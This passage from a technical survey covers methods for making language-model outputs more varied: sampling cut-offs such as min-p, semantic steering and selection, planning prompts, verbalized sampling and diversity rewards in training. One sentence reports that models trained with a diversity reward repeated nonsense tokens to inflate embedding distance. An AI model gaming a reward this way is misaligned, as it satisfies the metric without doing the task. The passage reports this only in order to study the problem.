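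They also ran about 6,000 GPU-hours of tests on GSM8K, with nine models in both base and tuned versions. They tried the same number of settings for each rule, because a rule with more attempts has more chances of a lucky score. Min-p scored about the same as the others. In a blog post on the dispute, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p was better for the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

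Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper in reply. They restored the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, and ran a second study with people. The first study's software applied the temperature after the cut-off, which weakens the effect of every cut-off, and the second study applied the temperature first. At temperature 3, stories made with min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 out of 10 for quality, and those made with top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2.

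Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p clearly beats the other methods only in settings where they all do badly. In the second study, plain sampling at temperature 1 scored 7.4 for quality, well above 5.8. Min-p had no clear lead in diversity either. It scored 7.1 at temperature 2, compared with 7.0 for top-p at temperature 2 and 6.7 for plain sampling at temperature 1, each with a standard error of about 0.35. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute one higher figure for min-p, 7.8, because they calculate 5.8 from the published data.

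Both sides accept that min-p protects text quality at high temperatures, but the evidence does not show that high temperature with min-p yields better or more varied writing than an ordinary setting. The strongest remaining argument for min-p is a GSM8K test with 20 settings for each rule, in which Mistral 7B's correct solutions were more varied with min-p than with top-p at similar accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues measured only accuracy in their own GSM8K runs, so their results don't settle this point. However, a single small model is a narrow basis for a general claim.

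### Why one fixed temperature misleads

A temperature that works well with one cut-off rule can work badly with another. Nguyen and colleagues still defend comparing rules at the same temperature, arguing that users choose a temperature and keep it. In their own results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K at temperature 1.5, min-p at 0.05 scored 67% and top-p at 0.9 scored 48%, but at each rule's best temperature the scores were 85.1% and 84.9%. The 19-point gap reflects how well the rules work at high temperatures, which matters only to someone with a reason to use temperature 1.5.

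La Rosa's experiments show when that tolerance helps. He ran 13 open models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Those six mostly failed by rambling to the length limit or never stating an answer, and they did not give more wrong answers. Every cut-off rule improved their accuracy at 1.3, and the best one restored it to within six points of its level at 0.7.

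In the robust models, no rule clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. Each test had only 50 questions, so a gain of up to 9 points remains possible. Post-training also affects fragility. Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. La Rosa measured accuracy, not variety, so his results show when cut-offs prevent breakdowns but not whether they make good answers more diverse.

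Small differences in accuracy between rules also take many answers to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban found that two rules with different settings almost always produce different text eventually, yet their accuracies barely differ. By their estimate, detecting a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A fair comparison of variety should follow Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who tried many temperatures and cut-offs for every rule, set a minimum validity, and compared each rule's most diverse setting that met it.

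### Changing the settings from token to token

Raising a fixed temperature adds randomness at every step of an answer, including the many steps with only one sensible continuation. Suppose a 200-token answer has five steps where several ideas are possible, and a high temperature gives invalid tokens a total probability of 1% at every step. Only 13% of answers would be valid, since 0.99^200 is 0.13. Raising the temperature at only those five steps would make 95% valid. Adaptive temperature methods aim to do this, for example by setting the temperature from the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

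Some evidence supports varying the temperature during generation. La Rosa reports that Troshin and colleagues (2025) attribute the losses that high temperatures cause in mathematics to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. Results in creative writing are less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues tested a dynamic temperature ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. Without a cut-off, it beat plain sampling at temperature 1 in only 35% of comparisons. A similar version with min-p won 52%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. These tests measured which text a judge preferred, so they provide little evidence about variety.

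Another approach keeps the same set of tokens at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by cutting the ranking where the model's raw scores drop sharply. Its win rate was still 52.8% at temperature 10, where top-k and top-p had broken down. At temperature 1, however, top-k, top-p and min-p were within a point of one another on GSM8K, and La Rosa notes that the rules in that study separate only above temperature 2. Such a rule can cut in the right place if the scores drop where the valid tokens end. But neither it nor an adaptive temperature changes the ranking, so neither can move a good token above a bad one.

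## Sampling for differences in meaning

Temperature and cut-off rules act on one token at a time, so ten runs can still express the same idea in different words. Semantic-diversity sampling uses the meaning of finished or unfinished answers to make a set of them more varied, without changing the model's weights. It has three main designs. Steering methods compare answers while the model is writing them and steer them toward different meanings. Selection methods draw many finished answers and keep a small, varied subset. Planning methods have the model choose several different plans and then write one answer for each.

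### Steering answers apart

Steering grew out of beam search, an older alternative to random sampling. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called beams, extends each by every possible next token, and keeps the most probable results. These usually come from the same partial answer and differ only in their last few words. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) split the beams into groups and penalized each later group for resembling the earlier ones. This added little computation, but too strong a penalty made the text ungrammatical. The simplest version compares only tokens, so it counts "sofa" in one group and "couch" in another as different.

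COD3S compares sentences by meaning. Weir and colleagues turned each sentence's embedding into a code of 16 zeros and ones, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar codes. They trained models on 10 million cause-and-effect pairs to write the code first and then the sentence. To get varied answers, the software picks probable codes that differ from each other in at least three digits, and the model writes a sentence for each.

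The best version produced 9.4 distinct sentences out of ten per input on average, compared with 4.5 for beam search, but it did not beat ordinary random sampling. The short codes also lose detail. Their similarity correlates with human ratings at 0.65, compared with 0.86 for the full embeddings.

SemDiD works on the embeddings directly and needs no training. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, describe a procedure with five parts:

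1. The software starts one group of partial answers for each answer wanted. The first group always takes the most probable token and sets the standard for quality.
2. Every other group gets its own direction in embedding space, at right angles to the others. A partial answer scores well if its embedding lies in its group's direction from the embedding of the question.
3. A single token barely changes the meaning of a text, so the model writes about three continuations of each partial answer. Each one runs for up to ten tokens or to the next punctuation mark, and the software scores its embedding.
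4. A repulsion score penalises a continuation for its similarity to the nearest other group. Over the first ten steps, repulsion gradually replaces the fixed directions, which could otherwise push a long text somewhere that makes no sense.
5. A quality check discards continuations that the model finds too improbable compared with the first group. The rest get a combined score, quality × diversity / (quality + diversity), which favours balance. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09.

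The check uses probability only as a minimum, because Shi and colleagues found that very improbable answers were mostly wrong but that, above a moderate level, higher probability did not indicate better quality. The minimum should stop a direction from ruining the text, but it may also remove good answers that post-training has made very improbable, which are among those a diversity method ought to recover.

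The tests covered nine tasks in reasoning, question answering and translation, with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main measure was the share of questions for which the model generated at least one right answer. With 25 answers per question, SemDiD raised this share by between 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 5.2% on MMLU-Pro+, a harder multiple-choice test. The gains were modest when another model picked the best of the generated answers.

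SemDiD needs about three times the computation of beam search with groups and takes 25–35% longer. With 25 groups, three partial answers in each and three continuations of every partial answer, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling does for 25 answers, enough for more than 200 ordinary answers. The tests compared methods at equal numbers of final answers, not equal computation, so SemDiD's advantage is clearest when checking an answer takes far more resources than generating one.

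Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*. It trains a small extra network while the model writes, and does not compare finished embeddings. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar patterns, and the method favours tokens that lead to those patterns. They report that reasoning models using the method needed fewer tries to reach a right answer in mathematics, science and programming.

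### Drawing many answers and keeping a few

Selection needs no change to how the model generates text. The software draws, say, 100 answers, groups them by meaning and keeps one from each group. K-means can form the groups by dividing the answers' embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It always returns that number, so it will split one idea across several clusters if the answers contain fewer distinct ideas. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) describes another method, which groups two answers together if each entails the other.

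Shi and colleagues tested selection on school mathematics and other reasoning problems. They drew 100 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, clustered them by their embeddings and kept the most probable answer in each cluster. When they kept 25 answers, up to 95% of the problems had a right answer in the set, compared with 92% for the 25 most probable answers. When they kept three, the advantage was 3 to 4 percentage points. On one problem, 22 of the 100 answers were right, and five of the ten answers kept from ten clusters were right.

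The SemDiD paper describes this approach as too computationally demanding in practice and presents SemDiD as a substitute that needs less computation. But at the settings above, generating 100 ordinary answers takes less than half as many tokens as generating 25 with SemDiD. The paper's main comparisons did not include selection, so they do not show that steering is the better use of computation.

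Selection becomes expensive when the model strongly favours a few ideas. Suppose a model asked to name a café proposes a pun on "bean" 70% of the time, a street name 20%, the owner's name 9% and a name from a local legend 1%. The chance that an idea with probability p is missing from K independent answers is (1 − p)^K, which gives the average number of distinct ideas in the pool:

| Answers drawn | Distinct ideas, on average | Answers drawn per distinct idea |
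|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 125 |

Going from 20 answers to 100 adds only 0.6 of an idea on average, and the legend is still missing from 37% of pools of 100. Suppose there is a fifth good idea, a name in the local dialect, that the model never proposes. Neither more draws nor a different clustering method can add it to the set. A real model usually gives such an idea a tiny probability instead of zero, but if that probability is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 draws for an even chance of the idea appearing at least once.

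Spacing the draws evenly makes a pool of a given size more useful. All possible answers can be placed around a circle, each with an arc proportional to its probability. Independent draws are random points on the circle, and several may land on the same arc. Arithmetic sampling picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly from it, so 100 draws will always include any answer with a probability of at least 1%. Each draw, taken alone, still gives every answer its original probability.

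Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, improves this by placing tokens with similar meanings next to each other on the circle. In the usual order, "Christmas" and "christmas" can be far apart, so two evenly spaced draws can land on both. Sato tested the method, called DAST, on four small models with survey questions such as what people do before leaving for work. With three answers per question, evenly spaced draws covered 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human replies than independent draws, and the new token order added at most another 0.33 points. DAST takes about two microseconds per token. Its guarantee is weak for long answers because the arc of any exact text is extremely short.

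### When the embedding rewards the wrong difference

Steering and clustering depend on an embedding model to tell ideas apart. Suppose a set already contains "Time is a river", and the two candidates are "Time is a thief" and the river comparison rewritten as a formal paragraph with a heading. An embedding model that is sensitive to format might place the rewrite at a distance of 0.35 from the original and "Time is a thief" at 0.25. A method that adds the most distant candidate would then choose the rewrite, which repeats an idea already in the set.

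Something similar appears in Shi and colleagues' examples. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. All five SemDiD solutions they print find that nine eggs remain and multiply by two. One adds up the used eggs before subtracting them, and the others subtract them directly. Otherwise the solutions differ in layout and phrasing. On a map of the embeddings, however, SemDiD's solutions were more evenly spread than those from ordinary sampling, which Shi and colleagues interpret as more diverse approaches.

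Across the whole test set, SemDiD's mean embedding distance was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for sampling at temperature 1. Differences in layout could account for some of that gap. SemDiD also found a right answer for a larger share of questions, which is better evidence that part of the variety was useful.

A bigger embedding model barely helped in the selection test. With ten answers kept, a model with 0.5 billion weights scored 91.7% and one with 1.5 billion scored 91.8%. The embedding model's size may matter less than what it learned to treat as similar.

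Optimising hard for embedding distance makes the problem worse. According to *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models trained with a reward for diversity began to repeat nonsense tokens, which differed from run to run and so raised the embedding distance between runs.

### Choosing a plan before writing

Planning methods create the differences before the model writes any answers, so they need no embedding to make the answers differ. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) tests two versions with four models on five open-ended tasks, including stories, poems and debate arguments. In one version, the model writes 20 short outlines in a single call, each a list of four to six keywords, and then writes a separate answer from each outline. In the other, the model lists features that could vary, such as tone, with several values for each, and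 a program picks combinations that differ as much as possible.

On prompts from *NoveltyBench*, 20 ordinary answers from Qwen3-4B contained 11.0 functionally different ones on average, while 20 answers written from outlines contained 13.9, with no loss of quality. G2, a method that steers token choices towards novelty, gave only 5.5, though its answers scored higher for quality than ordinary ones. Outlines helped GPT-5 mini less, raising the count from 15.3 to 16.8.

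Another model's ratings of how much the answers differed rose far more, from 2.4 to 5.0 out of 10 for Qwen3-4B. Outlines specify tone and perspective, and a judge can notice differences in these even when a user would gain little from a second answer.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that the outlines caused the variety. Answers written from the same outline were more similar to each other than answers written from different outlines. Forcing the outlines to share more features made the answers proportionally more alike.

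GROOT applies planning to problems with a checkable solution. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, first ask the model for a tree of decisions. The main branches are different strategies, and the smaller ones are choices that arise within a strategy. Their prompt illustrates the format with the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list:

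| Strategy | Next decision | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the whole list | Order | Ascending or descending |
| Scan the list and store numbers in a heap, which gives quick access to its largest or smallest item | What to store | Only the k smallest so far, or everything |
| Split the list around one number and continue in the part with the answer | Which number to split around | A random one, or the median of three |
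| Guess the answer and narrow the range | How to count the numbers below the guess | Scan the list each time, or sort it once |

In the same call, the model chooses four paths through the tree and describes each as an approach in prose. A separate call solves the problem with one approach as a hidden instruction. Any two paths diverge at a decision the model identified as important, which an ordinary list of approaches does not guarantee.

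Gurung and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on 1,833 programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 independent tries. With four tries per problem, GROOT solved 155, independent sampling solved 42, and independent sampling at temperature 1.5 solved 60. They estimate that independent sampling would need about 26 tries to match GROOT, assuming that the number solved grows linearly. But growth slows as tries are added, and a smooth curve through the measured results (60 problems with four tries, 379 with 64) gives about 17. The choice of problems also favours GROOT, because it includes only problems that independent sampling rarely solved.

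GROOT is mainly meant to produce training data. Gurung and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the correct solutions from each method, then gave it ordinary prompts without planning. The table shows how many hard problems the model solved in 64 tries, averaged over two benchmarks not used in training.

| Source of the training solutions | Tries per training problem | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
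| No further training | – | 5.2% |
| Independent sampling | 4 | 5.2% |
| Independent sampling | 64 | 6.5% |
| Independent sampling, temperature 1.5 | 64 | 7.9% |
| GROOT | 4 | 15.5% |
| Plain list of approaches with probabilities | 4 | 17.5% |
| GROOT, wrong solutions only | 4 | 12.8% |

Independent sampling did not close the gap even with sixteen times as many tries, and even GROOT's wrong solutions made better training data than the correct ones from independent sampling. The plain list, adapted from verbalized sampling, did slightly better here than GROOT's tree, so the results are stronger evidence for varying the approaches than for using a tree. After further reinforcement learning, GROOT led with 18.0% to the list's 16.0%.

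On the full problem sets of the two benchmarks, training on GROOT's solutions slightly lowered the success rate of a single try, from 21.8% to 20.6%, but raised success within 64 tries from 34.3% to 40.9%. The gains were on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest tier of one benchmark, success within 64 tries rose only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

Because of the planning call, generating GROOT's training data takes about 1.25 times as much compute per problem as four independent tries. The trained model also writes longer answers, and 28% of them reached a limit of about 8,000 tokens, up from 3% before training. Comparing methods by number of tries therefore understates how much compute GROOT uses.

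Plans can still be alike if the model draws each one in a separate run, because the most probable plan will keep coming up. *Gacha Decoding* avoids this by using an outside random number generator to make the choices. The model first names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, characters and point of view. It lists options for the first decision, and the generator picks one with equal probability. The model then lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. Six decisions with five options each allow 15,625 different plans, far more than a model could list.

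With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per open-ended request, this method raised the Vendi score to 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling. The score counted only answers whose quality was above 95% of the average for ordinary sampling. About 55 of the method's answers were as varied as 256 from list prompting, but the saving in computation is smaller because the model works through a series of decisions before writing each answer. The variety increased with more capable models, which are better at listing distinct options, and persisted when the model always took its most probable token. The method cannot pick an option that the model never lists.

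## Asking for several answers in one prompt

Asking a chatbot for several answers at once requires no outlines, embeddings or extra software. In one example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about cars all returned the same one, about a flat tire and a fork in the road. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities returned five different puns.

### One answer, a list or a distribution

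*Verbalized Sampling* divides prompts into three levels. An instance-level prompt asks for one answer, a list-level prompt asks for several, and a distribution-level prompt asks for several with a probability for each. The researchers explain why the results differ by imagining a completely collapsed model, which always returns its single most probable text. If the prompt asks for a list, that text is a list, and a program can pick one item from it.

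Suppose the base model would tell joke A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

| Request | What the collapsed model always writes | Chance of A, B and C after picking one |
|---|---|---|
| A joke | A | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Three jokes | A, B, C | 33% each |
| Three jokes with probabilities | A (0.5), B (0.3), C (0.2) | 50%, 30%, 20% |

The last row matches the base model only if the stated probabilities are right. The researchers prove that the errors carry over directly, so if every stated probability is within 0.05 of the base model's, the resulting chances are too. The proof shows that a list with probabilities can contain the base model's distribution, but not that a tuned model will write the correct numbers. It also assumes that the list includes every possible answer, which is feasible for weekdays but not for stories.

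Real models are not completely collapsed, but experiments confirm that asking for a list produces answers that separate requests miss. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a model generated one, five or ten paths per call. Asking for one path at a time produced only 11 distinct paths, and further calls added almost nothing, while the lists included others. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* also found more variety at comparable quality when the model could see its earlier answers.

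### Verbalized sampling

The procedure has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the model to write five possible responses to each query, each with its text and a numeric probability.
2. The prompt also says where to draw them from. One version asks for random responses from the full distribution. The other asks for responses from the tails, meaning unusual ones, and requires each to have a probability below 0.10.
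3. The program repeats the call until it has enough answers, so thirty answers take six calls.
4. The user keeps the whole set, or the program picks one answer, either evenly or according to the stated probabilities.

In one variant the model reasons before it writes the list, and in another the user asks for five more in the same conversation.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected thirty answers per prompt and measured semantic diversity as the mean pairwise distance between answers. The table shows the average of their published per-model scores, multiplied by 100, across nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

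| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of separate requests. Asking for a plain list alone accounted for 59% of that gain on stories, 66% on poems and 85% on jokes.

Human raters found a similar pattern for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with separate requests, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For stories, the list scored about the same as separate requests (2.76 against 2.74), but verbalized sampling scored 3.06, so asking for probabilities did increase diversity there. The raters saw the output of only one model per task, and a single person rated most of the pairs.

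Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers' quality out of 100. Verbalized sampling lowered the average score by three points on stories and by about one on poems and jokes. Weaker models lost more. GPT-4.1 mini's average for stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change.

The researchers compared verbalized sampling with a base model by having successive versions of Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, write poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With separate requests, the score was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference tuning, which is 23.8% of the base model's. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 30 throughout and was 66.8% of the base model's after preference tuning.

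The method reached 66.8% of the base model's variety, leaving about a third missing. Some of the missing variety may have come from poor poems, because the score doesn't filter for quality. The comparison also measures only the amount of variety, so the method could reach 66.8% with poems quite unlike the base model's.

Training data provides better evidence that the added variety is useful. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on them. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with problems from separate requests, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. Asking for further batches in the same conversation raised it to 37.5%.

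### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

When a model assigns a story a probability such as 0.08, that number can at most be an estimate of how common that kind of story is, because the probability of the exact text is extremely small.

The best evidence that models can make such estimates comes from a test on US states. The researchers asked models for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with a probability for each, and averaged the probabilities over ten runs. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. It was 0.44 for a plain list, which gives all fifty states equal weight.

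The models evidently have some idea of which states the web mentions most. However, the frequency of "Texas" on web pages is only a rough guide to how often a base model would give that answer, and the researchers call the test a proof of concept. Matching the web more closely is also useful only to someone who wants the typical mix, since the plain list is ideal for getting all fifty states equally often.

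In creative writing, asking for probabilities seems to work only as a prompting technique. The diversity scores above count all thirty answers equally and ignore the stated probabilities, so the request can have helped only by changing what the model wrote. The researchers also tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a "confidence" and a perplexity, which is low for likely text and high for unlikely text. All seven increased the variety of poems, and none was clearly best. If the method depended on accurate numbers, replacing a probability with a perplexity should have changed the results more.

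The limit on probability also acts like an instruction to give unusual answers. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 generally made poems, stories and jokes more varied. When models had to name items from a fixed set, coverage improved as the limit fell to about 0.1, but GPT-4.1's coverage slipped at 0.01. Lower limits often produced no answer, and answers were more often wrong as the limit fell. This is unsurprising, because low limits rule out many correct answers. The fifty US states, for example, have an average probability of 2%, so many of them fall above a limit of 1%.

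### A plain request for all answers

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks the model to list all the answers it can think of. Its measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality ratings divided by the total there would be if every answer were distinct and had the top rating. If 50 answers contain 30 distinct ones with an average rating of 4 out of 10, the score is 120/500, or 24%.

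One study collected 200 answers to each of the hand-written prompts in *NoveltyBench*. One pair of prompt formats put the request for a list after the question, one with probabilities and one without. The other pair used the system prompt from verbalized sampling, changed to ask for all possible responses instead of five.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
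| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized sampling's system prompt, without probabilities | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| Verbalized sampling's system prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The plain request did best with both models. Adding probabilities to it lowered the score, while adding them to the system prompt raised it slightly. Results were also mixed on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week. With 50 answers, adding probabilities raised Llama's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%.

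These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues count distinct good answers, while the earlier tests measured how far apart the answers were. A set can improve on one measure but not the other. Liu and colleagues also tested only two models, neither of them recent, and left out the instruction to draw from the tails. In both papers, asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. The tails instruction may still be worth adding when the answers in a plain list look conventional.

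### The cost of longer lists

Longer lists contain more distinct answers, but the answers are worse on average. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user prompts, using a model picked at random from 18 for each prompt. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10, while asking for all 50 at once gave 27.8 with an average quality of 3.7. On the hand-written prompts, the listed answers were about a third as long. Quality fell and varied more towards the end of a list.

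*Verbalized Sampling* found the same trade-off when it varied the number of answers per call from one to twenty, and it used five for creative writing. Asking for a single answer may work better for someone who will read only one or two.

A second drawback is that the items in a list are not independent, which matters when a program takes a vote. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate runs with repeated requests in one conversation on AIME 2025. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open reasoning models, separate runs followed by a majority vote solved more problems. Among the repeated requests, a bare "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to refine its solution. One plausible explanation is that models tend to keep the mistakes in earlier solutions they can see.

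### Choosing a different model for each prompt

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that no model gives the best set of answers to every prompt. They collected 50 answers from each of 18 open models on 1,000 real prompts, and counted a model as dominant on a prompt if it beat all the others by at least 5%. On 30% of the prompts, no model was dominant. More than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of prompts.

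OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest diversity coverage overall, at 23.8% on the test prompts. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was only 3.0. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 19% and 21%, with fewer but better distinct answers.

Choosing the best model for each prompt after scoring all their answers would raise coverage to 33.0%. This takes a lot of computation, and some of the gain is luck, because the highest of 18 noisy scores tends to overstate how good that model is. The researchers therefore trained a router, which predicts the best model before any model answers. For each model, a small classifier uses that model's internal representation of the prompt to estimate the chance that the model will be the best. The router sends the prompt to the model with the highest estimate.

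The router scored 26.3%, which closes about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and the ideal choice. It picked the best model only 24% of the time. Splitting the 50 answers between its top two models raised the score to 26.7%. The router also took two to three times as long as OLMo 2 1B, mainly because it often chose larger models.

The router's choices depend on the type of prompt. On the hand-written prompts, which were not in its training data, it was not significantly better than the best single model (39.3% against 38.6%). A variant that represented each prompt the same way for every model it judged scored higher, at 40.7%. When the prompts asked for one answer at a time, a router trained on list prompts scored 14.8%, below the best single model's 18.5%.

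### Using a random string to choose

Asking for a list makes the answers more varied, but they are no longer independent of each other. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a prompt that keeps each answer in a separate run. It tells the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose its answer.

The models often do this by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division. Suppose the model writes "k7Q". The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. For a coin flip, the model divides by 2, and the remainder of 1 could mean tails. For a choice with odds of 30 to 70, it could divide by 10 and choose the first option if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so it chooses the second.

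This works because small biases in the characters largely cancel out in the sum. If each character independently has an even code 70% of the time, the chance that the sum is even differs from one half by 0.5 × 0.4^n for a string of n characters. The difference is 0.2 for one character, 0.03 for three and 0.00005 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for independent characters. They also prove that strings with correlated characters can work if the rule for turning a string into a choice is drawn at random from a suitable family.

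The tests covered five models and five kinds of choice with stated odds, from coin flips to nine options with unequal odds. In 24 of the 25 cases, the string brought the model's choices closer to those odds. DeepSeek-R1's error on an even choice between three options fell from 0.106 to 0.005, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The exception was QwQ-32B's coin flips, which were already close to even.

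The evidence is weaker for open-ended requests. Misaki and Akiba report that on *NoveltyBench* the method gave more varied answers than paraphrasing the prompt or raising the temperature, with no loss of quality. But *Forty Shades of Blue* found that Qwen3-8B, when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, gave about 16 distinct shades with the string and 18 without.

This result comes from a single prompt and a small model, in a paper that promotes mode-conditioned training as a rival. It still suggests that the method has the same limit as *Gacha Decoding*. A coin-flip prompt gives the options, but the model has to come up with shades of blue itself, and it can't randomly choose one it hasn't come up with.

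### Asking in several languages

Multilingual prompting tries to widen the options themselves by drawing on what a model has learned from texts in different languages. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, describe three steps:

1. The software makes several versions of the question, for example in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each version tells the model that it is an assistant who speaks that language. A fuller version also gives the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.
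2. The model answers each version separately, and another model translates the answers into English.
3. The software combines the answers by joining them together, summarising them or picking one at random.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on 105 requests for the names of people in various professions, such as inspiring writers. They used entropy to measure how varied the names were in nationality, ethnicity and region. In a second test, the models agreed or disagreed with statements about social norms that divide people, such as whether it is wrong to keep one's health a secret.

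Multilingual prompting gave more variety than rephrased English prompts, a temperature of 1.3 or persona prompts without cultural details. When models were asked for names, it also gave more variety than showing them their previous answers and asking for new ones. With multilingual prompting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 5% for GPT-4o and the larger Llama model, and hardly changed for GPT-4o mini.

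The details of the prompt mattered. Translating the question without the sentence about the assistant did not increase variety. Cultural cues in English increased it, but by less, and the model then invented more facts, such as Chinese names that did not belong to real singers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) describes this sensitivity to wording and task as a general weakness of prompting methods.

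The test on names also favours the method. Suppose the English prompt returns ten American singers, the Chinese prompt ten Chinese singers and the Japanese prompt ten Japanese singers. The effective number of nationalities in the combined list is three, although each prompt produced only one. This helps a user who would otherwise see only Americans, but the Japanese prompt could return the same ten singers every time.

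## Rewarding a model for varied answers during training

A developer who can train a model can reward it for giving answers that differ from one another. This changes the model's probabilities permanently, whereas prompts and sampling settings make its answers more varied only while those are in use.

Ordinary reward training doesn't encourage variety, because it scores each answer separately and raises the average score. Suppose a model can suggest three café names that each earn a reward of 0.8. Its average reward is 0.8 whether it always suggests the first name or suggests all three equally often. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting all the probability on one of several equally good answers is an optimal solution. Once a model leans towards one name, nothing in the objective moves it back, and a KL penalty only holds it near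 its starting point.

As with Olmo 3, the narrowing affects correct answers too. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares small Qwen2.5 models' correct solutions to six sets of mathematics problems before and after GRPO. On every set, the solutions' embeddings were closer together after training, and the diversity score fell by 27% to 50%.

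Variety is also useful when the reward itself is uncertain. Suppose 60% of café owners prefer a name with a pun, 40% prefer one with a local reference, and the model doesn't know which kind of owner is asking. Suggesting one name of each kind gives every owner something they like, while suggesting two puns pleases only 60% of them. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea by replacing the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards and scoring sets of answers rather than individual ones.

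Most methods keep the ordinary reward and add a separate reward for varied answers. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so the software can compare them and adjust each one's reward. The methods vary in how they measure difference and how they weigh it against quality.

### Preferring rare answers among the good ones

Preference tuning usually contrasts the best answer in a pool with the worst. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which two answers form the pair:

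1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The software sets aside a good group near the top of the range of scores and a poor group near the bottom. A setting called ρ fixes their size. If scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%, the good group starts at 8 and the poor group ends at 4.
3. The preferred answer is the rarest one in the good group, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the poor group.
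4. Training then proceeds exactly as in DPO.

When ρ is 0, the method is ordinary DPO, and when ρ is 50%, every answer falls into one of the two groups. An answer can count as rare if the model gave it a low probability, if its words seldom appear in the other answers, or if a larger language model picked it as the most unusual.

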